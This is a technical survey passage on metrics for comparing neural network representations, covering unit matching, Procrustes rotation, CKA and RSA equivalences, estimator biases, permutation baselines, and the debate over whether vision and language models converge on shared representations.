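Averaging signed correlations can also hide a match between units that differ only in sign. In the earlier example, network B is network A after a quarter turn. A's first unit matches B's second perfectly, but A's second unit is the exact negative of B's first. The correlations are 1 and −1, so their average is 0, the same as for the original pairing. This problem does not arise between the outputs of two ReLU layers, which are never negative, but it can in a residual stream.

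The distances, unlike the correlations, depend on the scale of each unit. Godfrey and colleagues correct for this by dividing every column by its length before searching for the best permutation. They convert the distance δ into a similarity, 1 − δ/(2√D), which equals 1 for a perfect match. Columns at right angles to their partners still score 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29, so a moderate score can indicate a weak match. Across 32 pairs of small convolutional networks, the average was 0.62 at an early layer and 0.44 at a later one. Allowing any orthogonal transformation raised these to 0.77 and 0.51, so most of the mismatch at the later layer remained.

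*Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) extends soft matching from units to whole layers. It matches layers and units at the same time, so the two networks can have different depths.

Stricter matching can reveal differences that flexible mappings hide. Khosla and Williams compared four image classifiers with brain scans of people looking at 1,000 images. Linear regression from the classifiers to the brain responses gave similar scores for every combination of model and brain region. Soft matching, which is stricter, put convolutional networks closer than transformers to the ventral stream, a set of visual areas involved in recognising objects. However, each voxel in a brain scan pools the activity of many neurons, so matching a voxel's response is weaker evidence about single neurons than matching a neuron's response would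 be.

In *Measuring the Measures*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested whether metrics could separate families of models, such as convolutional networks and transformers, in a set of 35 vision models. They measured separation with d′, the difference between the average similarity within families and the average similarity across families, divided by the typical spread of the scores. Soft matching reached 3.59, ahead of Procrustes alignment at 3.03 and linear regression at 2.02. Representational similarity analysis, which does not match units, scored higher still at 3.95, so a metric can tell these families apart without being sensitive to axes. The test assumes that models in the same family should have similar representations, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge may not always hold.

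### The structure of the best rotation

Matching treats units as indivisible. Procrustes analysis allows them to mix, and the pattern of mixing then shows how far the two coordinate systems agree. Its best map is the orthogonal matrix O that minimises ‖XO − Y‖. One can compute it from the singular value decomposition

XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, which gives O = UVᵀ.

If O has one large entry in each row, each unit of X corresponds to roughly one unit of Y. If the rows are dense, the corresponding features spread over many units.

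The map belongs to the raw level because it depends on the axes. The leftover distance does not, since rotating X by Q and Y by R changes the best map to QᵀOR and the distance to

‖XQ(QᵀOR) − YR‖ = ‖(XO − Y)R‖ = ‖XO − Y‖,

where the last step holds because a rotation preserves length. A rotation can therefore turn a map with one entry per row into a dense one without affecting how well the two clouds fit.

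Chan and colleagues summarise the map by its inverse row entropy. The squared entries in each row of an orthogonal matrix add up to 1, so they can serve as a probability distribution. The score is 1 minus the average entropy of these distributions, divided by its largest possible value:

H_inv = 1 + (1 / (D ln D)) Σᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ² ln Oᵢⱼ².

The sum is never positive, so the score lies between 0 and 1. The score uses squared entries, so it ignores their signs. The quarter turn between networks A and B scores 1 because each row has one entry of size 1. A 45-degree turn scores 0 because it spreads each row evenly over both units.

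Chan and colleagues do not give the value that unrelated axes would produce, but it follows from the geometry of random directions. If one network's axes undergo a uniformly random rotation, the best map becomes uniformly random too, whatever it was before. Each row is then a random direction in D dimensions. The squared entries of such a direction follow a Dirichlet distribution with every parameter equal to 1/2, and their expected entropy is

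ψ(D/2 + 1) − ψ(3/2) ≈ ln D − 0.73,

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. Dividing by ln D and subtracting from 1 gives a baseline of about 0.73/ln D.

For D = 1,536, a width found in some small language models, ln D is 7.34 and the baseline is 0.10. At D = 4,096, the baseline is 0.09. The logarithm also makes mid-range scores higher than one might expect, as the following values for D = 1,536 show.

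| How each row spreads its squared weight | Inverse row entropy |
|---|---|
| All on one unit | 1 |
| Evenly over 2 units | 0.91 |
| Evenly over 10 units | 0.69 |
| Evenly over 39 units | 0.50 |
| Random direction | 0.10 |
| Evenly over all 1,536 units | 0 |

A score of 0.5 therefore means considerable mixing. The lowest score Chan and colleagues report, 0.108, is only slightly above the score for a random rotation.

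A score near the baseline can occur even when the main features have not moved. The formula O = UVᵀ discards the singular values in Σ, so directions in which the two networks barely vary together influence the map as much as the strongest ones. Noise in many weak directions can then make the map look random. If there are fewer inputs than units, XᵀY does not have full rank and part of the map is arbitrary. Comparing the score with the score after a random rotation, and repeating the comparison on only the leading principal components, would help to separate these cases.

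*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) puts soft matching and Procrustes analysis on a common scale by measuring the average correlation between the mapped units and their targets. This avoids having to interpret the entries of O, but it measures the quality of the fit rather than how much mixing the fit required.

### Matching features instead of units

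All these metrics can miss a shared feature if no single unit represents it. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have units by giving each feature a direction that involves several units. This works if the features are sparse, meaning few are active for any one input. Two networks may then have the same features but combine them differently in their units.

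Longon and colleagues calculate how much this lowers matching scores. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If a unit in one network represents a single feature while its partner mixes n features equally, including that one, their correlation is 1/√n, or 0.58 for three features. If units in one network combine features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while those in the other combine 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on, matched units share one feature and have a correlation of 0.5, even though both networks represent the same features.

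They propose matching features extracted by a sparse autoencoder instead. This small network rewrites activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and reconstructs the original activations from that list. If the true features are sparse enough, the mixing preserves enough information about them, and the recovery method is exact, then it recovers the same features from both networks, up to order and sign, and matching them gives a perfect score.

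Longon and colleagues first tested this on toy networks that compressed 64 known features into 8, 16 or 32 units. Networks trained from different random weights arranged their shared features differently, and almost no unit had a mixture of features that correlated above 0.5 with that of a unit in another network. Matching autoencoder features instead of units raised the score substantially with 16 and 32 units but lowered it with 8, perhaps because the 8-unit networks had few features in common.

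Longon and colleagues then compared pairs of ResNet-50 networks and pairs of vision transformers, each trained on ImageNet from different random weights. In the transformers, matching features raised the score at both layers tested, more so at the deeper one. In ResNet-50, it raised the score at the deep layer but lowered it at the intermediate layer. The researchers suggest that the intermediate layer has simpler features that need little disentangling, so the autoencoder's reconstruction errors outweigh the benefit.

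Superposition may not fully explain the gain in transformers. Their activations came from the output of a feed-forward block, which the network adds directly to the residual stream. The axes there may differ by an arbitrary rotation between training runs, in which case features that do not depend on the axes would match better than units even without superposition. The ResNet-50 activations came from just before a ReLU, so rotation is less likely to explain the gain at its deep layer.

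Mismatches between features can come from the autoencoders as well as from the networks. When Longon and colleagues used linear regression to predict one network's features from the other's, the results were generally worse than when they predicted units from units. Regression can remix the axes freely, so this drop suggests that the extracted features lose information or add noise. They also note that autoencoders do not extract features consistently, and that an autoencoder might construct new features instead of recovering those the network uses.

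Another approach compares concepts instead of reducing similarity to a single score. In *Beyond Scalars*, Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2025) combine concept discovery with similarity analysis to find which concepts vision transformers share and which are specific to one model. They define a concept as a nonlinear manifold instead of a single direction, and report that this works better than linear alternatives in a sanity check. Of the four vision transformers they compared, those trained with more supervision tended to show less semantic organisation. However, matching concepts that are curved regions of activation space requires describing their shapes as well as their axes.

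## The geometry level: the global shape of the activation cloud

Geometry-level metrics can ignore rotations and still detect shears because a rotation cancels in the Gram matrix, whereas a shear does not. For an orthogonal matrix Q and an invertible matrix A,

(XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ,

(XA)(XA)ᵀ = X(AAᵀ)Xᵀ.

The product AAᵀ equals the identity only if A is orthogonal, so other linear maps can change inner products. For example, a shear that adds the first unit of network A to the second moves the first cat from (2, 0) to (2, 2) and leaves the truck at (0, 1), which raises their inner product from 0 to 2.

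### Distances, inner products and alignment

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two tables of dissimilarities. In network A, the squared distances are 1 between the two cats, 5 between the first cat and the truck, and 4 between the second cat and the truck. In network C, whose second unit is four times as large, the same three distances are 16, 20 and 4.

The researcher still has to choose how to compare the two lists. Spearman's rank correlation uses only the rank order of the entries in each list, so two representations count as similar when they rank the pairs of inputs similarly, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains. Pearson's correlation compares each entry's deviation from its list's average. Cosine similarity compares the entries themselves, so adding a constant to every distance changes the score.

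Linear CKA compares inner products instead of distances. With the columns of X and Y centred, it is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

The numerator is, up to a constant factor, the sum of the squared covariances between every unit of one network and every unit of the other. It also equals tr(XXᵀYYᵀ), the sum of the products of matching entries in the two Gram matrices. CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between the two centred Gram matrices, treated as vectors.

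Procrustes distance is what remains after the best rotation or reflection:

d²(X, Y) = min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗.

The nuclear norm ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Dividing ‖XᵀY‖∗ by ‖X‖ ‖Y‖ gives a similarity between 0 and 1 that isotropic scaling doesn't change. Kendall's theory of shape defines shape as what remains of a set of points after removing position, size and rotation. Its distance between two shapes is the angle whose cosine is this similarity. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) applied this approach to neural networks and also allowed reflections, since reordering units can require one.

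All these scores equal 1 for networks A and B, which differ by a rotation. For A and C they disagree widely.

| Score | A with C |
|---|---|
| RSA, Spearman correlation | 0.50 |
| RSA, Pearson correlation of squared distances | −0.04 |
| RSA, cosine similarity of squared distances | 0.79 |
| Linear CKA | 0.64 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.85 |

The name "Procrustes similarity" refers to more than one formula. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* defines it as 1 − d/‖Y‖, which does not remove differences in scale and depends on which network is Y. For networks A and C, this version gives 0.37 if Y is C and −0.26 if Y is A.

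### How the metrics are related

The difference between RSA and CKA is smaller than the table suggests. Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, showed that the two largely coincide once RSA includes a centring step. Let g be the column of squared lengths of the rows of X, G the Gram matrix and **1** a column of ones. The table of squared distances is

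D = g**1**ᵀ + **1**gᵀ − 2G.

Let H be the matrix that subtracts the mean from every column. Because H**1** = 0, centring D on both sides removes its first two terms and leaves

HDH = −2HGH.

The factor −2 appears for both networks, so it cancels in the cosine similarity. RSA with squared Euclidean distances, centring and cosine similarity is therefore exactly linear CKA. The result does not cover the version of RSA that uses Spearman's correlation, which is difficult to analyse mathematically.

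*An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) shows what centring changes with an example of three inputs. One network puts the first input apart from the other two, which coincide, while a second network puts the first input midway between the other two. Linear CKA between the networks is 0. Without centring, the cosine similarity of the squared distances is 1/3, the lowest value possible for three points in a plane, so an uncentred score of 1/3 can mean that two geometries are as different as possible. Williams leaves open whether centring is always desirable.

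By the same result, CKA with an RBF kernel equals centred RSA on the transformed distances 2 − 2exp(−‖x − x′‖²/ℓ), where ℓ sets the kernel's width. These distances level off near 2 when x and x′ are far apart.

Procrustes distance is usually computed by fitting a rotation, but it can also be computed from the two centred Gram matrices without any fitting. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) proved this in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*. Procrustes distance equals the Bures distance between the Gram matrices, a measure physicists use to compare quantum states. The Gram matrix method also works for networks of different widths, where it gives the same answer as adding columns of zeros to the narrower activation matrix and then fitting a rotation.

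Their paper also puts CKA and Procrustes similarity in nearly the same form. With K for a centred Gram matrix,

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖K_X‖ ‖K_Y‖),

(Procrustes similarity)² = ‖XᵀY‖∗² / (‖K_X‖∗ ‖K_Y‖∗).

The first formula adds up the squared singular values, while the second adds up the singular values and then squares the total. CKA therefore gives much more weight to the largest ones. Harvey and colleagues found that the two scores can differ by a factor of two or three, and concluded that researchers should not expect them to be interchangeable.

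*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) describes the contrast differently, saying that Procrustes analysis penalises differences in shape while CKA penalises differences in alignment. This wording could mislead, since both measures ignore rotations. The paper also reduces each set of responses to its 15 leading principal components before the Procrustes fit, which removes many of the weak directions that Procrustes would otherwise weight more heavily than CKA does.

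### Which scores are true distances

A researcher with hundreds of networks may want to cluster them, and many clustering methods assume that dissimilarity behaves like a distance. It should be symmetric, equal zero only for equivalent representations, and satisfy the triangle inequality, which means the distance from X to Z can't exceed the distance from X to Y plus the distance from Y to Z. Without the triangle inequality, two networks can both be close to a third but far from each other, so it is unclear whether all three belong in one cluster.

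One minus CKA violates the triangle inequality. If CKA is 0.87 between X and Y, 0.87 between Y and Z, and 0.50 between X and Z, the dissimilarities are 0.13, 0.13 and 0.50, and the first two add up to only 0.26. Taking the arccosine of each score fixes this. The angles are then about 30, 30 and 60 degrees, so the first two add up to the third.

*Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (Lange, Kwok and colleagues, 2022) explains why the arccosine works. Centring a Gram matrix and scaling it to length 1 makes it a point on a sphere, and the arccosine of CKA is the length of the arc between two such points. Using this arc length, Lange and colleagues also trace a network's layers as a path from the input pixels to the correct labels, and measure how far each layer has advanced along the shortest route.

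Procrustes distance satisfies the triangle inequality in both its ordinary and angular forms. Williams and colleagues prove more generally that minimising the distance over any group of orthogonal transformations gives a true distance between equivalence classes. Permutations form such a group, so the theorem also covers one-to-one matching of units. Linear regression fails the symmetry condition for a distance, because predicting Y from X gives a different score from predicting X from Y.

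Williams and colleagues compared 48 regions of the mouse brain and found at least one violation for 14 of the 1,128 pairs with Spearman RSA and for 17 pairs with one minus the Procrustes similarity. The second measure did much worse on 2,000 image networks from a public collection, with violations in about 10% of the pairs they sampled from the first layer. Even rare violations can have visible consequences. In the brain data, replacing one minus the similarity with the arccosine of the similarity changed the tree that hierarchical clustering produced, and the two trees were only about 85% similar.

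A true distance also makes it easier to map the models. Williams and colleagues placed each brain region or network at a point in Euclidean space, aiming to preserve the shape distances as closely as possible. About 20 dimensions gave a good fit, but two, the usual number for a plot, distorted the distances severely. A two-dimensional map of models can therefore show clusters that are absent from the original distances.

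### The directions that decide the score

The weight that CKA gives to large directions follows from writing it in terms of principal components. Let λᵢ be the variance of X along its i-th principal component and uᵢ the column of its scores on that component, scaled to length 1. Let μⱼ and vⱼ be the same for Y. Then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢᵀvⱼ)² / ( √(Σᵢ λᵢ²) √(Σⱼ μⱼ²) ).

Each pair of components counts in proportion to the product of their variances. If two networks have similar variances, a direction with ten times the variance of another counts a hundred times as much.

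A single unusual unit can therefore decide the score. Suppose that two networks each have 1,001 uncorrelated units. One unit responds identically in both and has ten times the standard deviation of the others, which are unrelated across the networks. With enough inputs to ignore sampling error, CKA is

100² / (100² + 1,000) = 0.91,

even though the networks agree on only 9% of their variance. Procrustes similarity is 100/1,100, or 0.09.

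Which answer is more useful depends on what the weak directions contain. If they are mostly noise, it helps that CKA gives them little weight. But a rare feature may also produce little variance, since it is inactive for most inputs, and its absence from one representation would hardly change the CKA score.

Rescaling every unit to the same variance removes the influence of an outlier unit, but it makes the score depend on the axes, because rotating a cloud and then rescaling its units gives a different shape from rescaling alone. Removing the leading principal components from both networks and recomputing CKA avoids this problem. If the score drops sharply, those components were responsible for most of it.

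### Moving part of the cloud

A group of inputs can dominate CKA, just as a direction can. Davari, Horoi and colleagues showed in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2023) that moving a subset of the points can change CKA greatly while the classes remain linearly separable.

Take a centred activation matrix X and shift a share ρ of its rows by a distance c, along a direction in which X has no variance. Let s be a column with the entry 1 − ρ for each input that moves and −ρ for each that stays. The new centred Gram matrix is

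K + c²ssᵀ.

For a large enough shift, the second term outweighs everything else. It records only which inputs moved. CKA between the original and shifted clouds then approaches

(ρ / (1 − ρ)) · (‖m‖² / r²) · √d.

Here m is the mean position of the moved inputs before the shift, r² is the mean squared distance of all inputs from the centre, and d is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ². The participation ratio measures how many directions the cloud effectively fills, and equals k if the variance is spread evenly over k directions. If the moved inputs were centred on the cloud's centre before the shift, m is zero and CKA falls towards zero.

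The shift does not have to be large. The table lists the distance, as a multiple of r, that lowers CKA to about 0.5 for a cloud with a participation ratio of 20.

| Share of inputs moved | Shift that halves CKA | Procrustes similarity after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.3 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 0.85 |

These shifts need not affect a linear readout. Since X does not vary along the chosen direction, a readout fitted to X can give that direction zero weight. The shift then leaves the readout's output unchanged for every input, so the classes remain just as separable.

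CKA drops because the distances between the moved and unmoved inputs have changed, which a geometry-level metric should detect. The drop does not imply that the networks no longer represent the same classes. A high CKA can also be misleading, because two otherwise unrelated networks have a CKA close to 1 if they place the same tenth of their inputs far from the rest. The term ssᵀ then dominates both Gram matrices.

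### Too few inputs, too few units

CKA can also be high for two networks that have nothing in common. Suppose that X and Y contain independent, normally distributed random numbers, with N inputs and D units each. Every diagonal entry of a Gram matrix is the squared length of one input's activations, which is positive whatever the input. The product of two matching diagonal entries is therefore positive too, and these products inflate the numerator. The expected score is approximately

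D / (N + D).

For layers of 4,096 units, this gives the following values.

| Inputs | CKA of two unrelated random layers |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 |

Real layers have correlated units, so the participation ratio d replaces D. With 1,000 inputs and a participation ratio of 50 in both layers, the expected score for unrelated networks is only about 0.05. The bias therefore depends on the layers as well as the number of inputs, so a researcher comparing layers of different dimensionality may mistake a difference in bias for a difference in similarity. Procrustes similarity has a similar bias. For unrelated random layers with many more inputs than units, the score is about 0.85√(D/N), or 0.17 for 4,096 units and 100,000 inputs.

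The usual correction removes the diagonal. CKA is a normalised version of HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which statisticians developed to test whether two sets of variables are independent. Kornblith and colleagues point to an unbiased estimator of HSIC by Song and colleagues. Let K̃ and L̃ be the two uncentred Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero. The estimator is

[ tr(K̃L̃) + (**1**ᵀK̃**1**)(**1**ᵀL̃**1**) / ((N − 1)(N − 2)) − 2·**1**ᵀK̃L̃**1** / (N − 2) ] / (N(N − 3)).

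The last two terms in the brackets perform the centring. Using this estimator in the numerator and denominator of CKA gives debiased CKA. Its average for unrelated networks is close to zero, so individual scores can be slightly negative. Debiased CKA is not perfectly unbiased, because a ratio of two unbiased estimates can be biased.

A permutation baseline serves as a check on any metric. The researcher shuffles the rows of Y, so that each input's activations in one network are paired with a random input's activations in the other, and recomputes the score many times. Shuffling preserves the shape of each cloud and destroys only the correspondence between them. For ordinary linear CKA, the average over all possible shuffles has an exact formula,

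√(d_X d_Y) / (N − 1),

where d_X and d_Y are the participation ratios of the two centred samples. For networks A and C, which have three inputs, this baseline is 0.66. Their CKA of 0.64 is therefore no higher than chance.

The shuffle must keep related inputs together. Neighbouring words in a sentence and successive frames of a film have related activations, so shuffling them individually makes the chance scores vary too little and a small similarity look significant. Shuffling whole sentences or films avoids this. Even then, a score above chance shows only that the two networks have something in common, which may be just a shared response to brightness or sentence length.

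Metrics that ignore more transformations generally need more inputs, because a flexible alignment can fit chance patterns in the sample. Williams and colleagues confirmed this in convolutional networks. When they treated every combination of channel and image position as a separate unit, the shape distance kept rising as they added images, even up to all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. It leveled off with far fewer images when they aligned only the channels and gave each position its own row in the data matrix.

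Recordings from brains add another difficulty, because an electrode array captures only some of the neurons in an area. Choosing neurons at random leaves the expected Gram matrix correct up to scale, but each entry then contains sampling error. The denominator of CKA squares those errors, so they add up instead of cancelling, and the score falls. Consider two independent random samples of D neurons from the same large population. Their CKA should be 1, but for normally distributed responses it is about

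D / (D + d + 1),

where d is the participation ratio of the whole population's responses to the inputs used. With 100 neurons and a participation ratio of 50, this is 0.66. Too few neurons can therefore hide a perfect match, whereas too few inputs can create a false one. Setting the diagonal to zero does not solve the problem of missing neurons, since errors in the other entries remain. One remedy is to estimate each Gram matrix twice, from separate halves of the neurons, and to multiply the two estimates where the formula calls for a square.

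Cross-validated distances apply the same idea to measurement noise. The researcher multiplies the difference between two activity patterns in one set of measurements by their difference in an independent set, instead of squaring a single difference. If the true patterns are identical, the product averages zero. Some estimates will be negative, and van den Bosch and colleagues advise keeping them, because replacing them with zeros would bring the bias back. They recommend cosine similarity only for cross-validated or noise-free distances, because it is sensitive to this bias. They also describe versions of cosine similarity and Pearson's correlation that account for the dependence between entries in a dissimilarity table, which arises because all the distances from one stimulus share the same measurement of it.

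### The same geometry from different features

Large samples and unbiased estimators do not explain why two geometries agree. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, showed that systems that rely on entirely different features can have nearly the same dissimilarity matrix if those features vary together across the stimuli. For example, light bulbs and balloons are both round and shiny, while dogs are neither, so a system that represents only shape and one that represents only shininess would arrange these objects in the same way.

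In one experiment, researchers trained a VGG-16 image classifier on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and others on photographs with one added coloured pixel, whose position revealed the class. The networks trained on the altered photographs learned to rely on the pixel, classifying those images perfectly but performing near chance on the originals. The ordinary network ignored the pixel.

The RSA scores depended on the positions of the pixels. In one condition, the researchers put the pixels for two classes close together if the ordinary network represented those classes similarly. On images with the pixel, the RSA score between the pixel-reading network and the ordinary network was then about as high as between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower if the positions were unrelated to the ordinary network's geometry or reversed it. All the pixel-reading networks scored low on images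 without the pixel.

Dujmović and colleagues found a similar result in recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques. A network that relied on a small patch in each image matched the monkeys' neural geometry as well as a network trained on natural photographs did, as long as the patches were in suitable positions.

In these experiments, the researchers arranged the pixels or patches to imitate a geometry they had already measured. To test whether such a coincidence could arise more naturally, they used only the category structure of a popular image set. They placed pixels for animate things closer to one another than to those for inanimate things, and pixels for faces closer to one another than to those for bodies. With this arrangement, a network that read the pixels matched human brain responses as well as a normally trained network did. Random positions gave a significantly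 lower score. Many real features, such as colour and texture, may follow the same hierarchy of categories. The experiments show that such confounds are plausible but, as Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge, not whether they explain existing results.

Better stimuli can address much of this criticism. If shape and shininess vary independently, the two hypothetical systems will produce different geometries. Similarly, removing the pixel in the experiments exposed the difference between the networks. Statistical inference helps with a narrower problem. The methods van den Bosch and colleagues describe resample the stimuli to estimate how much a score would vary with another set of the same kind. If shape and shininess always vary together in that kind of stimulus, they will do so in every resample.

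Dujmović and colleagues recommend testing systems on more varied stimuli, running controlled experiments, and combining RSA with other methods. They list CKA among these methods, but it adds little to RSA because the two are nearly equivalent, as Williams describes. Two systems with the same distances between stimuli will score highly on both. An experiment that changes one feature at a time is more informative.

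Whether the high score counts as an error also depends on how one defines a representation. Dujmović and colleagues contrast two philosophical views, externalism and holism. For an externalist, a representation gets its content from its relation to things in the world, so a network that responds to a pixel does not represent what a monkey's visual cortex represents. For a holist, the content lies in the relations among representations, so matching geometries are enough for two systems to represent the same thing. But even a holist must specify the stimuli for which the geometries match, since the same two networks scored high on images with the pixel and low on images without it.

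## The geometry level: neighbourhoods, topology and distances within the manifold

CKA, RSA and Procrustes analysis combine all pairs of inputs, near and far, into one number. Two networks with a middling score might arrange the inputs similarly overall but differ in which photographs of cats they place closest together, or the reverse. These metrics also usually measure distance in a straight line, even if the activations lie on a curved surface. Other geometry-level metrics compare only close neighbours, the links that connect the cloud of activations, or distances along the surface, and each is insensitive to different distortions.

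### Overlap between neighbourhoods

The k-NN overlap measures how far two networks agree about which inputs are close to each input. Let Sᵢ be the k inputs nearest to input i in one network, and Tᵢ the k nearest in the other. With N inputs, the score is

overlap = (1/N) Σᵢ |Sᵢ ∩ Tᵢ| / k.

In networks A and C from the earlier example, with k = 1 and straight-line distances, the second cat is the nearest neighbour of both the first cat and the truck. The second cat's nearest neighbour is the first cat in A but the truck in C, so the overlap is 2/3.

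The overlap depends only on the order of the distances from each input. Replacing every distance with its square root changes the shape of the cloud but leaves the overlap at 1. Stretching one direction lowers the overlap only if it changes which inputs are neighbours.

If two networks have nothing in common, each neighbour in one has a probability of k/(N − 1) of being a neighbour in the other, so the expected overlap is

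k / (N − 1).

The chance level of nearest-neighbour overlap is 0.5 for the three photographs and about 0.01 for 1,024 inputs with k = 10. It is the same for every layer, whereas the chance level of linear CKA grows with the number of directions that the activations fill, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* points out.

The choice of k sets the scale of the comparison. At k = N − 1 every input is a neighbour, and the overlap is 1 for any two networks. The scale also depends on the number of inputs. Ten neighbours are about the closest 1% of 1,024 inputs but the closest 0.001% of a million. In a small set, two networks may give a car the same nearest neighbour because there are few other cars. In a larger set, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose for a vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for a language model.

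### The dispute over convergence

These details became important in a dispute about the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that neural networks converge towards a common representation of the world as they grow and train on more data, whether they learn from images, text or something else. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes the original evidence. Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to vision models and the images' captions to language models, then computed the k-NN overlap with k = 10. More capable language models shared more neighbours with the vision models, but CKA showed only a weak trend.

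*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* raises two objections to such trends. First, larger models tend to have wider layers, which increases the chance level of CKA. Second, Huh and colleagues reported only the best-matching pair of layers for each pair of models. A 24-layer model and a 32-layer model have 768 layer pairs between them, and the highest of 768 chance scores will be well above the average. Deeper models can therefore look more alike simply because there are more pairs to search.

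The paper corrects for both effects by extending the permutation baseline to the whole search:

1. Shuffle the captions, using the same shuffle for every layer.
2. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
3. Repeat this many times, and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the results exceed.
4. Convert the observed score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to 0 if s is below τ.

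A perfect match still scores 1, and a match no better than chance scores 0. The researchers applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, then measured how strongly each metric correlated with the language models' capability.

| Metric | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| k-NN overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

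The models' representations increasingly matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. CKA with a narrow RBF kernel, which depends mainly on short distances, showed no alignment after calibration. The paper therefore proposes the "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge towards shared local neighbourhoods rather than a shared global geometry.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the calibration itself may have removed the global trend. The threshold τ tends to come from the layers with the highest chance level, which need not be the layers that match best. For example, a small model with a best CKA of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.20 would have a calibrated score of 0.25, while a larger model with a best CKA of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.40 would have a score of 0.17. The larger model would therefore appear less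 similar after calibration. This cannot happen in the same way with k-NN overlap, because its chance level is the same for every layer.

In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the CKA trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best pair, calibration did not reverse the trend at middle depth or at the last layer. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. The calibrated results show that a high CKA between large models can be mostly due to chance, but they are weak evidence that the underlying similarity stops growing.

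There is also a reason why networks might share neighbours without sharing distances. Shi and colleagues analysed a simplified model of contrastive learning, in which a network learns to put related inputs close together. Two learners with different training objectives ended up with the same order of distances but different distances. If D is a squared distance for the first learner, the second learner's is

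2(1 − e^(−D/2t)),

where t is a setting called the temperature. With t = 0.1, squared distances of 0.1, 1 and 2 become 0.79, 1.99 and 2.00. Every neighbourhood is the same, but the second learner hardly separates far from very far, so CKA stays below 1 however much data the learners have. However, trained networks that did not meet the model's assumptions contradicted several of its predictions.

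### How fine the agreement is

Koepke and colleagues question the local evidence as well. They kept the number of neighbours, k, at 10 and searched for them among more and more inputs. The overlap between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 with 1,024 inputs to 0.008 with 15 million. That is still far above chance, which is less than one in a million. But identical representations would agree at every scale, so Koepke and colleagues regard the low score as evidence against convergence.

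Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to the change of scale. Two networks differ on a neighbour when an input is among the k nearest in one network but not in the other. With more inputs, the k nearest lie closer, so a smaller difference between the networks is enough to change which inputs are among them.

Overlap does not always fall this way. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap between 0.35 and 0.62 in the same larger sets. The overlap between vision and language models also remained stable when Koepke and colleagues increased k with the number of inputs, so that it always covered the nearest 1%. With a million inputs, the tendency for better language models to overlap more with vision models vanished at k = 10 but returned when k covered the nearest 1%. Vision and language models thus seem to group inputs similarly at a coarse scale.

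Koepke and colleagues found the same pattern in ImageNet photographs with long captions. For each measure, they compared the score between vision and language models with the score between two vision models. The vision-language score was 83–92% of the vision-vision score with CKA, but only 51–58% with RSA using Spearman's correlation. When they kept only the three leading principal components of each representation, RSA between vision and language rose from 0.55 to 0.75. CKA shows a smaller gap because it gives most weight to these components.

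The trend may also be levelling off. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models. When they measured capability with reasoning benchmarks, recent models did not continue the original trend. The trend partly continued on two benchmarks closer to next-word prediction. They did not enlarge the vision and language models together, so a fixed vision model may have limited the result.

### Near and distant pairs on one scale

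A CKA of 0.5 and a k-NN overlap of 0.1 do not show that two networks agree more globally than locally, because the scores have different scales. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, address this with neighbourhood-weighted RSA. They rank the distances between all pairs of inputs in each network, as in ordinary RSA with Spearman's correlation, and then give nearby pairs more weight:

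r = Σ Wᵢⱼ (uᵢⱼ − ū)(vᵢⱼ − v̄) / √( Σ Wᵢⱼ (uᵢⱼ − ū)² · Σ Wᵢⱼ (vᵢⱼ − v̄)² ).

Here uᵢⱼ and vᵢⱼ are the ranks of the distance between inputs i and j in the two networks, ū and v̄ are their weighted averages, and the sums run over all pairs of inputs. With equal weights, the formula gives ordinary RSA.

In the binary version, a pair has weight 1 if either input is among the other's k nearest neighbours in either network, and 0 otherwise. The graded version uses

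Wᵢⱼ = exp(−(Dᵢⱼ + D′ᵢⱼ) / 2τ),

where D and D′ are the distances in the two networks and a smaller τ gives more weight to close pairs.

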